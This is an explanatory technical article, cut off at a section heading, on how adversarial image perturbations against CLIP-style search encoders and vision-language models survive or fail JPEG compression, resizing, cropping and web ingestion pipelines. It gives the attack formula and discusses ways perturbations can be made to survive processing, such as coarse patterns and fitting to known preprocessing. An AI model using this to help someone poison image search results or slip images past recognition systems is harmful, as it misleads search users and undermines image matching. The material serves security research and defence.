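# Survival of adversarial images through compression, resizing and web ingestion pipelines

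## How a web image gets into a search index

An adversarial image is a picture altered slightly so that a neural network misinterprets it while people still see the original. Much of the early research on such images concerned classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. Image search engines use related networks that have the same weakness. An altered advertisement can appear in results for unrelated queries, and an altered private photograph can be missing from results that should contain it. Both outcomes require the altered pixels to reach the neural network, but they often change on the way because hosting sites, delivery networks and crawlers routinely recompress and resize images. Some researchers hold that this processing removes most attacks. Others have built attacks that survive it, and still others have built attacks that it triggers.

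### Search by embedding

A modern image search system uses an encoder, a network that turns its input into a long list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder for images and one for text. OpenAI trained it on captioned images to make the embeddings of matching pairs more similar and those of mismatched pairs less similar. A photograph of a skateboarder and the words "a boy on a skateboard" therefore have similar embeddings, even if nobody tagged the photograph.

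The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the embeddings point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (Zhang, Suya and colleagues, 2024) describes a search system that stores the embeddings of all its images. The system encodes each query, which can be text or another image, computes its cosine similarity to every stored image, and returns the few images that score highest.

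A small difference in cosine similarity can strongly favor one match over another, so an attacker does not have to move an embedding far. The opening example in the documentation of OpenAI's *CLIP* compares one picture with three captions, and "a diagram" receives a probability of 99.3%, against 0.4% for "a dog". Because the code multiplies each cosine by 100 before converting the scores to probabilities, the two captions differ by only about 0.055 in cosine similarity.

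Web search engines also use evidence beyond the image itself. Google says it combines computer vision with the image's alt text (the written description in the page's code) and the content of the surrounding page. An attack on the image's embedding changes only the computer vision signal.

### How an attacker builds a perturbation

The attacker's pixel changes are the perturbation, and the budget, written ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows a shift of eight levels in each. Within that limit the standard method is projected gradient descent. The attacker starts from the clean image and picks a target embedding, for instance that of a query the image should answer. One pass through the encoder gives the current similarity to the target. A backward pass then gives the gradient, which shows for every pixel value whether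 a small increase would raise or lower that similarity. The attacker moves every value one small step in the favourable direction, pulls back any value that has strayed outside the budget, and repeats:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\big\{\, x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{x_t} \cos(f(x_t),\, c)\big) \big\}$$

Here *x* is the original image, *f* the image encoder, *c* the target embedding and α the step size. The clip operation keeps every pixel value within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255.

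Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, ran essentially this loop against a classifier, changing each value by one level per step. For search, Zhang and colleagues used the average embedding of 100 sample queries as the target and ran 1,000 steps at a budget of 16/255. The resulting images surface for thousands of unrelated searches. Zhu, Ning and colleagues, in *Most and Least Retrievable Images in Visual-Language Query Systems*, optimized against a list of keywords instead. They raised an image's lowest similarity to any keyword on the list or, to hide the image, lowered its highest similarity.

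A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values. The adversarial changes to these values are each tiny, but they all push the embedding in the same direction, so their effects add up. The resulting pattern looks like faint noise but is fitted to exact pixel values, and anything that alters those values can stop the changes from working together. Zhu and colleagues observed that image transformations of the kind some retrieval systems apply weakened their perturbations.

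An attacker needs access to an encoder to compute the gradient. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target encoder, which is realistic when the system runs a public model such as CLIP. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a public substitute model and hopes it also works on the target encoder.

### The route of one photograph

Suppose an attacker perturbs a 4032 by 3024 pixel phone photograph and uploads it to a blog that runs on WordPress, a widely used publishing system. The blog uses Cloudflare, a company that delivers websites' content from its own servers. The ingestion pipeline is everything that happens between the upload and the finished embedding.

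WordPress normally keeps the uploaded file unchanged, although a site owner can have it converted to another format first. It then makes a set of smaller copies, plus a scaled-down full view for any image above 2,560 pixels. According to WordPress' *Client-Side Media Processing*, these copies have a default quality factor of 82, on a scale from 1 to 100 where lower values make the JPEG format round image detail more coarsely. WordPress (2016) proposed lowering the default from 90 to 82 after tests in which the change cut file sizes by about 25% on average. From version 7.1, the software that makes the copies depends on the uploader's browser. Recent versions of Chrome and Edge can make them using one image library, while Firefox and Safari generally leave the job to the web server and whichever library is installed there. As a result, the same file at the same quality setting can produce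 copies with different pixels.

The delivery network may process the image again. Cloudflare's *Optimize and transform images for the web* describes a service that resizes, crops and converts images on request, and sends WebP or AVIF to browsers that support them and JPEG or PNG to the rest. The default quality is 85, according to Cloudflare's *URL format*. Because the format depends on the requesting software, a crawler and a human visitor can receive different files from the same address.

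Next, a program called a crawler downloads pages and images for the search engine. The page's code determines which copy of an image it downloads, and this can matter more than any compression setting. Google says that it finds images through the `src` attribute, the main address in an image tag, and warns that some crawlers do not understand `srcset`, the list of alternative sizes. In the sample code in WordPress VIP's *Responsive images*, `src` points to a copy 300 pixels wide, while the original, 3,024 pixels wide, appears only in `srcset`. A crawler that follows `src` on such a page collects a perturbation that has shrunk tenfold in each direction before the search engine processes it.

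Downloading copies an image's bytes exactly unless the file is too large. Google states that its crawlers by default ignore everything after the first 15 MB of a file. Google (2026) adds that limits for image crawlers vary widely by product, but does not give the limit for Image Search.

Little is publicly documented about what happens after the download. The engine has to decode the file into pixels. Google mentions generating a thumbnail at crawl time, but its guidance for site owners doesn't give the thumbnail's dimensions, format or quality. It also doesn't specify which encoder is used, whether the encoder works from the thumbnail or the full download, or how the image is fitted to it. These settings matter most to an attacker because they apply to every image in the index, wherever it came from.

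The nearest open equivalent is img2dataset, a tool for downloading images from the web in bulk. In a benchmark, it downloaded the 5.8 billion images of the LAION-5B dataset in seven days on ten machines. By default, according to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, it fits each image into a 256 by 256 pixel square, averaging over areas when it shrinks an image, fills the leftover space with white borders, and saves the result as a JPEG at quality 95. The page also suggests checking downloads against recorded fingerprints of the files, though some good images fail this check because websites have changed them slightly since the fingerprints were recorded.

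The last stage is the encoder's preprocessing, which is public for CLIP. A copy of the code hosted by Hugging Face shrinks the image until its short side matches the encoder's input size, using bicubic interpolation (each new pixel is a weighted blend of its neighbours). It then crops to the central square and normalises the colour values. For one common version of the model, Hugging Face's *clip-vit-base-patch32 / preprocessor_config.json* sets the input size to 224 pixels.

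If the crawler picked up a copy of the photograph at 1024 by 768, CLIP's code reduces it to about 299 by 224 and then crops some 37 columns from either side, which removes a quarter of the picture and any part of the perturbation there. If img2dataset had processed the copy first, the whole scene would survive between two white bars, but at only 224 by 168 pixels. A crawler that fetched the full-size original would start with more detail, but each pixel reaching the encoder would combine about 182 original pixels. Normalisation loses no information, because it only subtracts a fixed mean from each colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation. A change of 8/255 in the red channel becomes 0.117 on the new scale.

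Even this public stage varies between implementations. OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, can crop the picture, pad it or squash it into a square, according to Mintlify's *Image preprocessing*. In the Keras programming library, *CLIPImageConverter* by default uses a simpler interpolation and does not smooth the image before shrinking it. Knowing that a company uses CLIP is therefore not enough to determine which pixels its encoder receives. Some companies do not use the public model at all. The vector-database firm Pinecone, whose image search application Zhang and colleagues attacked, runs a proprietary variant.

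### Planted images and submitted images

The photograph on the blog is an index-side attack, in which the attacker plants an image in the searchable collection and waits for other people's queries. In the worst case, the image is resized and lossily compressed three times (at WordPress, at Cloudflare and in the engine's thumbnail), then resized again at the encoder. An attacker who owns the website can turn off image processing at the hosting and delivery steps and serve a losslessly compressed file at any size, leaving only the search engine's processing. Uploading straight to a shop's catalogue or a social platform avoids the crawler, though the platform may recompress the image. Zhu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume this kind of direct access.

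In a query-side attack, the attacker submits the altered image to a reverse image search, perhaps to get a known picture past a system that should recognise it. The app may compress the file for upload, and the service then decodes, resizes, crops and normalises it. The image doesn't pass through a publishing system or delivery network, or wait for a crawler. The attacker sees the results at once and can try again. Survival figures measured on query images therefore probably overstate survival for images planted on somebody else's website.

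### Measuring survival

Attack success rate is the share of all attempts that reach the attacker's goal, measured before or after processing. Survival rate is the share of attacks successful on the unprocessed image that still work after processing. In search, the goal is often stated as recall at 1 (R@1), which here means the share of queries for which a given image is the top result.

Many papers report the opposite of survival. Kurakin and colleagues introduced the destruction rate, the fraction of successful adversarial images that a transformation *T* returns to their correct label:

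$$d = \frac{\sum_{k} C(X^k, y^k)\,\big(1 - C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\big)\, C\big(T(X^k_{adv}), y^k\big)}{\sum_{k} C(X^k, y^k)\,\big(1 - C(X^k_{adv}, y^k)\big)}$$

*C* equals 1 if the classifier gives image *k* its true label *y* and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of images that the classifier labels correctly when clean and incorrectly when perturbed. The numerator is the number of those images that it labels correctly again after the transformation. The survival rate is 1 − *d*.

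This definition can overstate an attacker's success because it counts an image as surviving if its label is still wrong, even when it is no longer the wrong label the attacker chose. That is reasonable when the attacker only wants to avoid recognition. But someone who wants an advertisement to appear for "running shoes" gains nothing if processing moves it to "garden furniture", so a survival rate for targeted search attacks has to count only images that still appear for the intended queries.

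Kurakin and colleagues' data show why a survival rate should not be reported on its own. They printed adversarial images, photographed the printouts with a phone and classified the photographs. Their attacks included a "fast" method, which takes a single step along the gradient, and the iterative loop described above, both with a budget of 4/255.

| Attack | Misclassified before photographing | Survival rate | Misclassified after | Clean images misclassified after |
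|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 66.7% | 53.3% | 47.1% | 27.5% |
| Iterative | 87.3% | 47.6% | 52.0% | 36.3% |

The fast attack has the higher survival rate, but the iterative attack leaves a larger share of images misclassified at the end because it fooled the classifier far more often to begin with. Photographing a printout also causes some clean images to be misclassified, and these failures happened to be more common in the iterative attack's set. After subtracting them, the fast attack's rate is again higher, at 19.6 percentage points versus 15.7. Each test started from only 102 randomly chosen images, so these differences are weak evidence about which attack is better.

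The error rate on clean images can even account for all of the apparent survival. In a separate test, Kurakin and colleagues kept only images on which the attack had worked with high confidence. With the weakest setting of an iterative attack aimed at the least likely label, 6.9% of the images were still misclassified after being photographed, compared with 7.8% of the clean versions.

In search, the matching baseline is how often an unaltered image comes up for the same queries. This can be very low. In one of Zhang and colleagues' benchmarks, the natural image that ranked first most often did so for 102 of 25,000 queries (an R@1 of 0.4%), while a single adversarial image ranked first for more than 21,000. Even if processing cut that number by nine tenths, the adversarial image would still rank first for more than 2,100 queries, about 20 times the baseline.

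## What JPEG, resizing and cropping do to a small perturbation

JPEG rounds away many of the pixel changes that make up a perturbation and adds errors of its own. Resizing averages each change with those in neighbouring pixels, and cropping moves the changes to new positions in the encoder's input. The damage depends on the perturbation's texture as well as its strength. Broad patches of change survive processing that destroys equally strong pixel-by-pixel noise.

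### The steps of JPEG

JPEG compression first converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into one brightness value and two colour values. Brightness is 0.299 times red plus 0.587 times green plus 0.114 times blue. The conversion loses almost nothing, but it puts much of a typical perturbation into the colour values. Suppose an attack adds or subtracts ε in each channel, with independent signs. The typical change is then about 0.67ε in brightness and slightly less in each colour value, so roughly two thirds of the perturbation's energy (the sum of its squared changes) is in colour.

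The software then subsamples the colour channels, because people see fine colour detail poorly. In the usual 4:2:0 setting, it replaces each 2 by 2 square of colour values with its average and keeps brightness at full resolution. If a perturbation changes the four colour values independently, averaging halves the typical size of the changes and leaves a quarter of their energy.

The software then cuts each of the three channels into blocks of 8 by 8 values. The JPEG standard, which ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, published in 1992, fixes the first block at the top-left corner of the image. After subtracting 128 from every value to centre the range on zero, the software applies the discrete cosine transform to each block:

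$$S_{vu} = \tfrac{1}{4}\, C_u C_v \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} s_{yx}\cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16}\cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16}$$

Here *s* is the value in row *y* and column *x*, and *C* is 1/√2 for index 0 and 1 otherwise. Each of the 64 coefficients *S* gives the strength of one wave pattern, with *u* half-cycles across the block and *v* half-cycles down it. The coefficient with both indices at 0 is eight times the block's average, and the one with both at 7 measures the finest checkerboard. This step also loses no information, since the coefficients determine the pixel values exactly. The squares of the coefficients add up to the same total as the squares of the pixel values.

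Most of the remaining loss comes from rounding. The software divides every coefficient by a number from a quantisation table, called the step, and rounds the result to the nearest integer. A decoder can only multiply back, so every coefficient it recovers is a whole multiple of its step. The standard offers an example table for brightness, called *T* below. Its 64 steps run from 10 to 121 and mostly grow as the patterns get finer, as every second row and column of it shows:

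| Half-cycles down the block | 0 across | 2 across | 4 across | 6 across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 10 | 24 | 51 |
| 2 | 14 | 16 | 40 | 69 |
| 4 | 18 | 37 | 68 | 103 |
| 6 | 49 | 78 | 103 | 120 |

The quality factor *q* scales the whole table. *Generating Images with Sparse Representations* (2021) gives the usual rule, which comes from the Independent JPEG Group, the makers of a widely used JPEG library:

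$$Q(q) = \left\lfloor \frac{s(q)\,T + 50}{100} \right\rfloor, \qquad s(q) = \begin{cases} 5000/q & q < 50 \\ 200 - 2q & q \ge 50 \end{cases}$$

At quality 50 the scale is 100%, so the quantization table applies unchanged. The colour channels use a coarser table, in which 51 of the 64 steps are 99 and the smallest is 17.

### A worked example at quality 50

In a flat mid-grey block, all 64 brightness coefficients are zero. Brightening every pixel by 4 levels raises the lowest-frequency coefficient to 8 × 4 = 32 and leaves the others at zero. JPEG divides this coefficient by its step of 16 and gets exactly 2, so rounding loses nothing. The decoder recovers 32, and every pixel comes back 4 levels brighter.

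If we instead add 4 to some pixels and subtract 4 from others at random, the energy is still 64 × 16 = 1,024, but it spreads over all 64 coefficients, giving each a typical size of 4. A coefficient rounds to zero unless it exceeds half its step, and half a step ranges from 5 to 60.5 in this table. On average, only about one coefficient per block stays nonzero, and rounding distorts that one too. For example, a coefficient of 6 with a step of 10 becomes 10.

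The same calculation at other settings shows how much the quality factor matters. The counts below treat the random pattern's coefficients as normally distributed.

| Quality factor | Smallest and largest brightness step | Coefficients above half a step, out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 and 121 | about 1 |
| 75 | 5 and 61 | about 6 |
| 82 | 4 and 44 | about 10 |
| 85 | 3 and 36 | about 12 |
| 95 | 1 and 12 | about 33 |

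WordPress uses JPEG quality 82 by default, Cloudflare 85 and img2dataset 95. The table applies to them only if their software uses the standard quantization tables, and not all software does. Cloudflare also often sends formats other than JPEG. Still, quality 95 is a much gentler test than quality 50, and a survival figure measured at one is a poor guide to survival at the other.

JPEG removes more of the perturbation from colour than from brightness. With a budget of 8/255 and independent signs, the typical change in a colour value is about 5 levels, and chroma subsampling halves it to about 2.6. JPEG rounds a coefficient to zero when it is smaller than half its quantisation step, and the smallest half-step in the colour table at quality 50 is 8.5, so practically none of the colour noise survives on a flat block.

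An attacker can design a perturbation instead of using random noise, but Liu, Liu and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Feature Distillation* that it can change any one coefficient by at most 8ε, with ε in levels. A quantization step larger than 16ε therefore always rounds the change away if the original coefficient was already a multiple of that step. For ε = 4, this applies to steps above 64, which make up 25 of the 64 steps in the quality-50 table. For ε = 8, the threshold is 128, and none of the steps reaches it. But changing one coefficient by 8ε uses all the energy the perturbation can have in that block, leaving none for the other 63 coefficients. To get through JPEG, an attacker has to give up most of the otherwise available patterns.

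Researchers disagree about how the energy of ordinary adversarial perturbations is distributed across frequencies. Liu and colleagues measured perturbations from the single-step "fast" attack and found them spread almost randomly over all 64 frequencies. They say standard JPEG is a poor filter for adversarial changes because some of this energy always lies in the low frequencies, where JPEG's quantization steps are small. In *MetaCloak-JPEG*, Fardin, Alam and colleagues (2026) argue instead that perturbations computed without regard to JPEG are concentrated in the high frequencies. They report that 56.5% of high-frequency energy survives compression at quality 50, compared with at least 95% for the lowest bands, but their proof of concept used only four images.

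### First compression and recompression

The flat grey block is a special case because its coefficients were already multiples of their steps. The same is true of any image that has been through JPEG before. Suppose an attacker opens a JPEG file, perturbs it and saves the result losslessly, and a website then compresses it again with the same table. A coefficient of 48 with a step of 16 is exactly three steps. If the attacker raises it by 7 to 55, which is 3.44 steps, rounding returns it to 48. Recompression erases every change smaller than half a step, apart from small errors caused by rounding pixel values to whole numbers.

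A first compression, by contrast, can amplify a small perturbation. In an image not yet compressed with this table, a coefficient might start at 55, which JPEG would round down to 48. A perturbation that adds 2 raises it to 57, or 3.56 steps of 16, which JPEG rounds up to 64, so a change of 2 becomes a change of 16. Liu and colleagues note that such rounding errors can be stronger than the perturbation that caused them.

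These jumps average out to the small change that caused them. If the original coefficient is equally likely to lie anywhere between two multiples of 16, adding 2 moves it over a rounding boundary one time in eight. Each crossing changes the rounded value by 16, so the mean change is still 2. A perturbation that pushes many such coefficients in a helpful direction therefore keeps its average push, though the rounding errors are much larger. This hardly applies in smooth parts of a photograph, where the fine-pattern coefficients are close to zero and far from any boundary, so small changes are rounded away. More of the perturbation survives in textured areas.

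Liu and colleagues therefore proposed compressing pictures with coarse steps inside the camera, before an attacker can alter them, so that a later compression with the same steps can erase the changes cleanly. A search engine can't control how a picture was first compressed, and the steps should rarely match by chance on the open web, since publishing systems resize before they compress and different services choose different settings. The standard table's step of 16 becomes 6 at WordPress's quality setting of 82 and 5 at Cloudflare's 85, so Cloudflare's copy of a WordPress image would be rounded to different steps.

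In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) tested whether JPEG weakens attacks on a classifier simply by adding noise. They took the change that JPEG at quality 75 made to each adversarial image, shuffled it randomly among the pixels, and added the shuffled version instead. The images stayed adversarial, although real JPEG often restored the correct label when the perturbation budget was 1/255. The shuffled noise had the same strength, so the benefit must come from how JPEG's changes line up with the image and the perturbation. They describe JPEG as projecting a perturbed image back towards the set of images that JPEG can produce.

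Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?*, examined what JPEG compression leaves of data poisons, perturbations that people add to their pictures to stop an image generator from learning the objects in them. They applied six poisons to 50 photographs with a budget of 16/256, the most any pixel value could change, and plotted how far each pixel value lay from the clean original. Before compression, the plot had two peaks near the edges of the budget, because the budget limits only the largest change and an attack can therefore push almost every pixel to that limit. After JPEG at quality 25, the two peaks merged into one bell-shaped curve centred at or near zero for all six poisons.

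Styborski and colleagues interpret this as random compression errors replacing a carefully optimised signal. The plot alone doesn't establish this, because it shows the sizes of the changes but not their arrangement. A surviving coarse pattern mixed with noise could produce the same bell-shaped curve. The comparison is also with the clean original, so the curve includes errors JPEG would have introduced in an unpoisoned photograph. Quality 25, with brightness steps from 20 to 242, is also far harsher than common web settings.

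Their own later test suggests that some of the signal does survive compression. On a larger set of photographs, when the training images were poisoned, the generator's pictures of the learned objects had an average similarity of 0.21 to the real ones. Compressing the poisoned images before training raised this to 0.37, compared with 0.45 for clean photographs compressed the same way.

### Resizing

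Shrinking an image from 1,024 to 224 pixels on a side merges about 21 pixels into each new one. If the software averages them, independent changes mostly cancel, and their typical size falls by a factor of about 4.6, the square root of 21. Noise of ±8 levels shrinks to less than ±2. In the earlier example of the phone photograph, each pixel that reaches the encoder combines about 182 originals, so the same noise shrinks by a factor of 13.5, to ±0.6 of a level.

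Broad patterns survive downsizing. If the perturbation consists of tiles 16 pixels wide, each brighter or darker by 8, most of the pixels in any average share the same sign. At 224 pixels the tiles are about 3.5 pixels wide and nearly as strong as before, except at their borders. More generally, an image can only represent waves at least two pixels long. Two pixels in the reduced image correspond to about nine in the original, and a good resizer removes anything finer.

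Whether a perturbation survives therefore depends heavily on the size at which the attacker computes it. Noise fitted to individual pixels of the 1,024-pixel file mostly averages out when the image is shrunk. If the attacker instead computes the perturbation at 224 pixels and enlarges it, each change covers about 21 pixels of the file, and shrinking the image largely recovers it.

Resizing also changes how much JPEG matters. In an 8 by 8 block, the pattern with two half-cycles has a wavelength of eight pixels, already too fine to survive the reduction from 1,024 to 224 pixels. Of the 64 coefficients, only the four with both indices equal to 0 or 1 carry much detail that reaches the image encoder, and JPEG at quality 50 rounds these in steps of just 11 to 16. Compressing a large image before shrinking it therefore removes mainly detail that the shrinking would have removed anyway. Compressing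 it afterwards, as a search engine does when it stores a thumbnail as a JPEG, rounds all 64 coefficients when the image is already close to the size the encoder receives.

*On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (Parmar, Zhang and Zhu, 2021) reports a related effect in unperturbed pictures. It compares face photographs saved as JPEGs at several sizes with lossless copies, using FID, a score that measures how much two sets of images differ in a neural network's internal features and is 0 when the sets are identical. Compression disturbed the features more in the smaller pictures, because shrinking the larger ones to the network's input size averaged out some of the JPEG errors. Saving 256-pixel faces at quality 75 gave a score of 21, while the scores of competing image generators on the same data typically differ by less than 1.

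This assumes that the resizer averages pixels properly, but not all software does. To shrink an image correctly, a program has to blur it first, and blur it more the further it shrinks. This blurring is called anti-aliasing. Parmar and colleagues found that PIL, a common Python image library, widens its blurring filter as the reduction grows. The default resizing functions in OpenCV, PyTorch and TensorFlow, three other widely used libraries, kept the filter at a fixed width however much the image shrank. The Keras conversion of CLIP's preprocessing also skips the smoothing by default.

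With a fixed-width bilinear filter, each new pixel blends at most four of the roughly 21 original pixels it replaces. Random noise then keeps about two thirds of its size, compared with about a fifth under full averaging, but the surviving pattern is only a sparse sample of the original. If a perturbation alternates between +4 and −4 from one column to the next, averaging cancels it. A program that shrinks the image fourfold by keeping every fourth column, starting with a +4 column, turns the fine stripes into a uniform brightening. This reappearance of fine detail as a false coarse pattern is called aliasing. An attacker who knows the resizer can exploit it, but without that knowledge the perturbation ends up scrambled.

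Parmar and colleagues measured how much resizing libraries differ by shrinking the same faces from 1,024 to 299 pixels, with PIL's bicubic filter as the reference. Their signal-to-noise figures correspond to differences of about 1.3 levels per colour value for PIL's bilinear filter (which also adapts its width), 3.3 for the PyTorch and TensorFlow bilinear filters, and 4.5 for keeping single pixels without any filter. The FID scores rose in the same order, from 0.64 to about 4.3 and then 7.4. A change of library can thus alter an unmodified photograph by nearly as much as an attack with a budget of 4/255, although these errors don't push the embedding towards any chosen target.

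### Cropping and alignment

Cropping leaves the remaining pixel values untouched. It removes whatever part of the perturbation lay in the discarded margin, and it moves the rest.

The move matters because the encoder's weights are tied to pixel positions. The common version of CLIP mentioned earlier divides its 224 by 224 input into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies every patch by the same fixed set of weights. Gradient descent fits each pixel change to the weight at its position. After a shift of a few pixels, each change is multiplied by the weight for a nearby position instead. A one-pixel shift is enough to disrupt a random ±4 pattern, because the shifted pattern has on average no correlation with the original. If the pattern is made of tiles 16 pixels wide, the same shift leaves 15 out of 16 columns unchanged.

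A crop does much less harm to the perturbation if the attacker expects it. CLIP's central crop is the same every time, so an attacker who runs the public code can compute the perturbation on the cropped picture and lose only the margins. Damage comes from crops made elsewhere, such as when an editor trims the picture or a publishing system automatically cuts a square preview. These crops can also change the later resizing. If an editor trims a 1,024-pixel square to 1,000 pixels, CLIP's code shrinks it slightly less than the attacker assumed, and the full pattern would span 229 pixels instead of the intended 224. The mismatch grows from one side of the image to the other, so no single shift would correct it.

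JPEG divides an image into 8-by-8 blocks starting at the top-left corner, so removing three columns from the left edge makes every new block straddle two old ones. The coefficients are then no longer multiples of their quantization steps, and the next compression adds rounding noise as a first compression would. With 4:2:0 subsampling, a colour block covers 16 by 16 pixels, so only crops by multiples of 16 from the top and left keep both brightness and colour on the old grid.

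### Testing the steps separately

Most experiments apply JPEG as a whole, which hides the contribution of each step. *Fine-tuning Multi-modal LLMs with ART* (Chudoba, Alyaev and colleagues, 2026) examined the steps separately. The team optimised each 256 by 256 pixel image so that a language model that accepts images does better on a text task, such as school mathematics, when the image accompanies the question. These images are not retrieval attacks, but they have the same weakness as adversarial images because their effect depends on exact pixel values.

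The team processed the images in several ways and measured each model's average percentage accuracy across five tasks. The bottom row gives the average for the ordinary pictures used to start the optimisation, which is roughly the accuracy to expect if processing destroyed the signal completely.

| Processing | Qwen3.5-0.8B | LFM2-VL-1.6B | Qwen2-VL-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 45.4 | 44.1 |
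| Chroma subsampling alone (4:2:0) | 55.1 | 40.9 | 10.2 |
| JPEG at 95, with subsampling | 54.2 | 41.2 | 10.1 |
| JPEG at 75, with subsampling | 44.2 | 38.0 | 9.8 |
| JPEG at 75, without subsampling | 59.8 | 45.4 | 42.0 |
| Enlarged to 512 pixels | 37.9 | 21.1 | 5.1 |
| Shrunk to 128 pixels | 35.4 | 24.9 | 5.3 |
| Unoptimised starting pictures | 34.7 | 15.1 | 5.3 |

Colour conversion alone changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points. Chroma subsampling accounted for nearly all of the accuracy loss at quality 95, and the loss was just as large at quality 100 when subsampling was on. Without subsampling, even quality 75 reduced accuracy by at most 2.1 points.

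The explanation is less simple at lower quality settings. Qwen3.5-0.8B lost 4.3 points from subsampling alone and none from rounding alone at quality 75, but 15.2 from the two together. Subsampling probably weakens the colour pattern enough for rounding to remove what it would otherwise have preserved. The models also differ widely. When Chudoba and colleagues averaged colour only horizontally, two models lost 1.2 points or less, but Qwen2-VL-2B still lost 33.5.

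Resizing did more damage than JPEG for every model, with losses of 21 to 39 points. It removed between two thirds and all of the gain that optimisation had made over the starting pictures. Shrinking to 128 pixels and enlarging again did as much damage as shrinking alone, so the lost detail is enough to explain the damage in that case. Enlarging to 512 pixels discards hardly any detail. Its effect more likely comes from alignment, because the models divide the larger picture into patches that each cover a smaller part of the pattern.

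These results transfer only partly to attacks on image search. The optimisation did not limit the size of the perturbation, and three quarters of the pixel values moved by more than 8/255. Changes that large often exceed the rounding steps, which would explain why rounding had so little effect. A perturbation that stays within 8/255 has a much smaller margin over those steps. The finding about colour should carry over better, because averaging removes the same share of a pattern regardless of its strength, and the same applies to shrinking.

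## The view that ordinary processing removes most attacks

An attacker fits a perturbation to exact pixels, but the web rarely delivers those pixels unchanged, so an attack that ignores processing should lose most of its effect. On this view, a search engine gets much of its protection from the decoding, shrinking and cropping it has to do to every image anyway.

Graese, Rozsa and Boult (2016) made the boldest early statement of this view in *Assessing Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks*, calling adversarial examples "an academic curiosity, not a security threat" for systems that read text. They took 10,000 perturbed images of handwritten digits that all fooled their classifier and made small changes like those a scanner introduces. Shifting the image by one column restored the correct label for 65.3% of them. Cropping the image from 28 to 27 pixels on a side and enlarging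 it again restored 78.3%, and lowered accuracy on clean digits by only 0.6 points. Turning every pixel fully black or white, a routine step in document reading, restored 99.2%.

These attacks were unusually easy to undo. The attacker raised the budget only until the label changed, so each digit was barely misclassified and weakening the attack slightly could restore the correct label. Someone attacking a search engine would keep optimising to raise the image's similarity to a query, so the attack could lose some strength and still work. The black-and-white step also has no equivalent for photographs.

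*NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) makes a similar argument about self-driving cars. A moving camera captures an object from changing distances, which alters the pattern of pixels. This severely disrupted most attacks in the paper's experiments.

### Measurements on photographs

Kurakin and colleagues compared several transformations on 1,000 photographs at a perturbation budget of 16/255. No transformation undid every attack, but blur, added noise and JPEG compression each undid far more than changes of brightness or contrast did, with rates reaching 80–90% for iterative attacks. Changing brightness or contrast undid less than 5% of the fast and basic iterative attacks, and less than 20% of those aimed at the least likely label. This fits the idea that perturbations depend on fine pixel patterns, since a brightness change moves all pixels together and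 leaves the pattern intact.

Their photographs of printed images show how the destruction rate depends on the attack and its budget:

| Budget | Fast | Iterative | Iterative, aimed at the least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |
| 4/255 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 8/255 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 16/255 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |

The last column is the closest to a search attack, because the attacker has to reach one particular label. It also overstates the attacker's success, because an image can count as surviving without keeping that label. The samples were small, but the three attacks rank in the same order at every budget, with the crude single-step attack surviving best.

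Attacks that fooled the classifier with high confidence were sometimes more fragile. When Kurakin and colleagues kept only images that the classifier got wrong with at least 80% confidence, the destruction rate from photographing rose from 52.4% to 77.5% for the iterative attack at 4/255. They suggest that the attack achieved this confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" between pixels, which photographing broke. An attacker who optimises harder without accounting for the processing may therefore produce a more fragile image.

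Dziugaite and colleagues measured how much JPEG's benefit depends on the size of the perturbation. They perturbed the ImageNet validation photographs with the single-step attack, saved them as JPEGs at quality 75 and classified them with OverFeat, a network that labelled 58% of the clean versions correctly.

| Budget | Accuracy before JPEG | Accuracy after JPEG | Share of lost accuracy recovered |
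|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.23 | 0.48 | 71% |
| 5/255 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 32% |
| 10/255 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 16% |

They concluded that JPEG alone is far from a solution. Attacks on search commonly use budgets of 8/255 or 16/255, where JPEG recovered little in this test. However, the single-step attack was also the most robust in Kurakin and colleagues' experiments, so these figures probably understate how well JPEG counters iterative attacks.

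Aydemir, Temizel and Taşkaya Temizel (2018), in *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples*, tested an iterative attack with a budget of 15/255 that cut a classifier's accuracy on 1,000 photographs to 1.6%. Mild JPEG compression, which changed pixel values by about 7 levels on average (31 decibels on the scale they used), raised accuracy only to 3.1%. Compression that changed them by about 14 levels raised it to 45.2%. JPEG had to introduce errors about as large as the perturbation before it helped much, and a publisher who cares how pictures look would avoid such settings.

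The same experiment compared JPEG with JPEG2000, a format that transforms the whole picture instead of separate 8 by 8 blocks. At equal distortion, JPEG2000 gave higher accuracy in nine of sixteen comparisons and JPEG in six, with one tie. JPEG2000 was clearly ahead only at maximum compression, where it restored accuracy on the iterative attack to 51.1%, compared with 22.9% for JPEG. At that setting, its files were about 5 KB and the JPEG files 9 to 11.5 KB, so it had probably discarded more of the picture along with the perturbation. Aydemir and colleagues do not report accuracy for clean images compressed the same way, so it is unknown how much the compression itself lowers accuracy.

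All of these tests used classifiers, but attacks on embeddings can be just as fragile. JPEG compression cut the success rate of attacks on ImageBind, an encoder for images, text and sound, from 100% to 5%.

### Preprocessing as a deliberate defence

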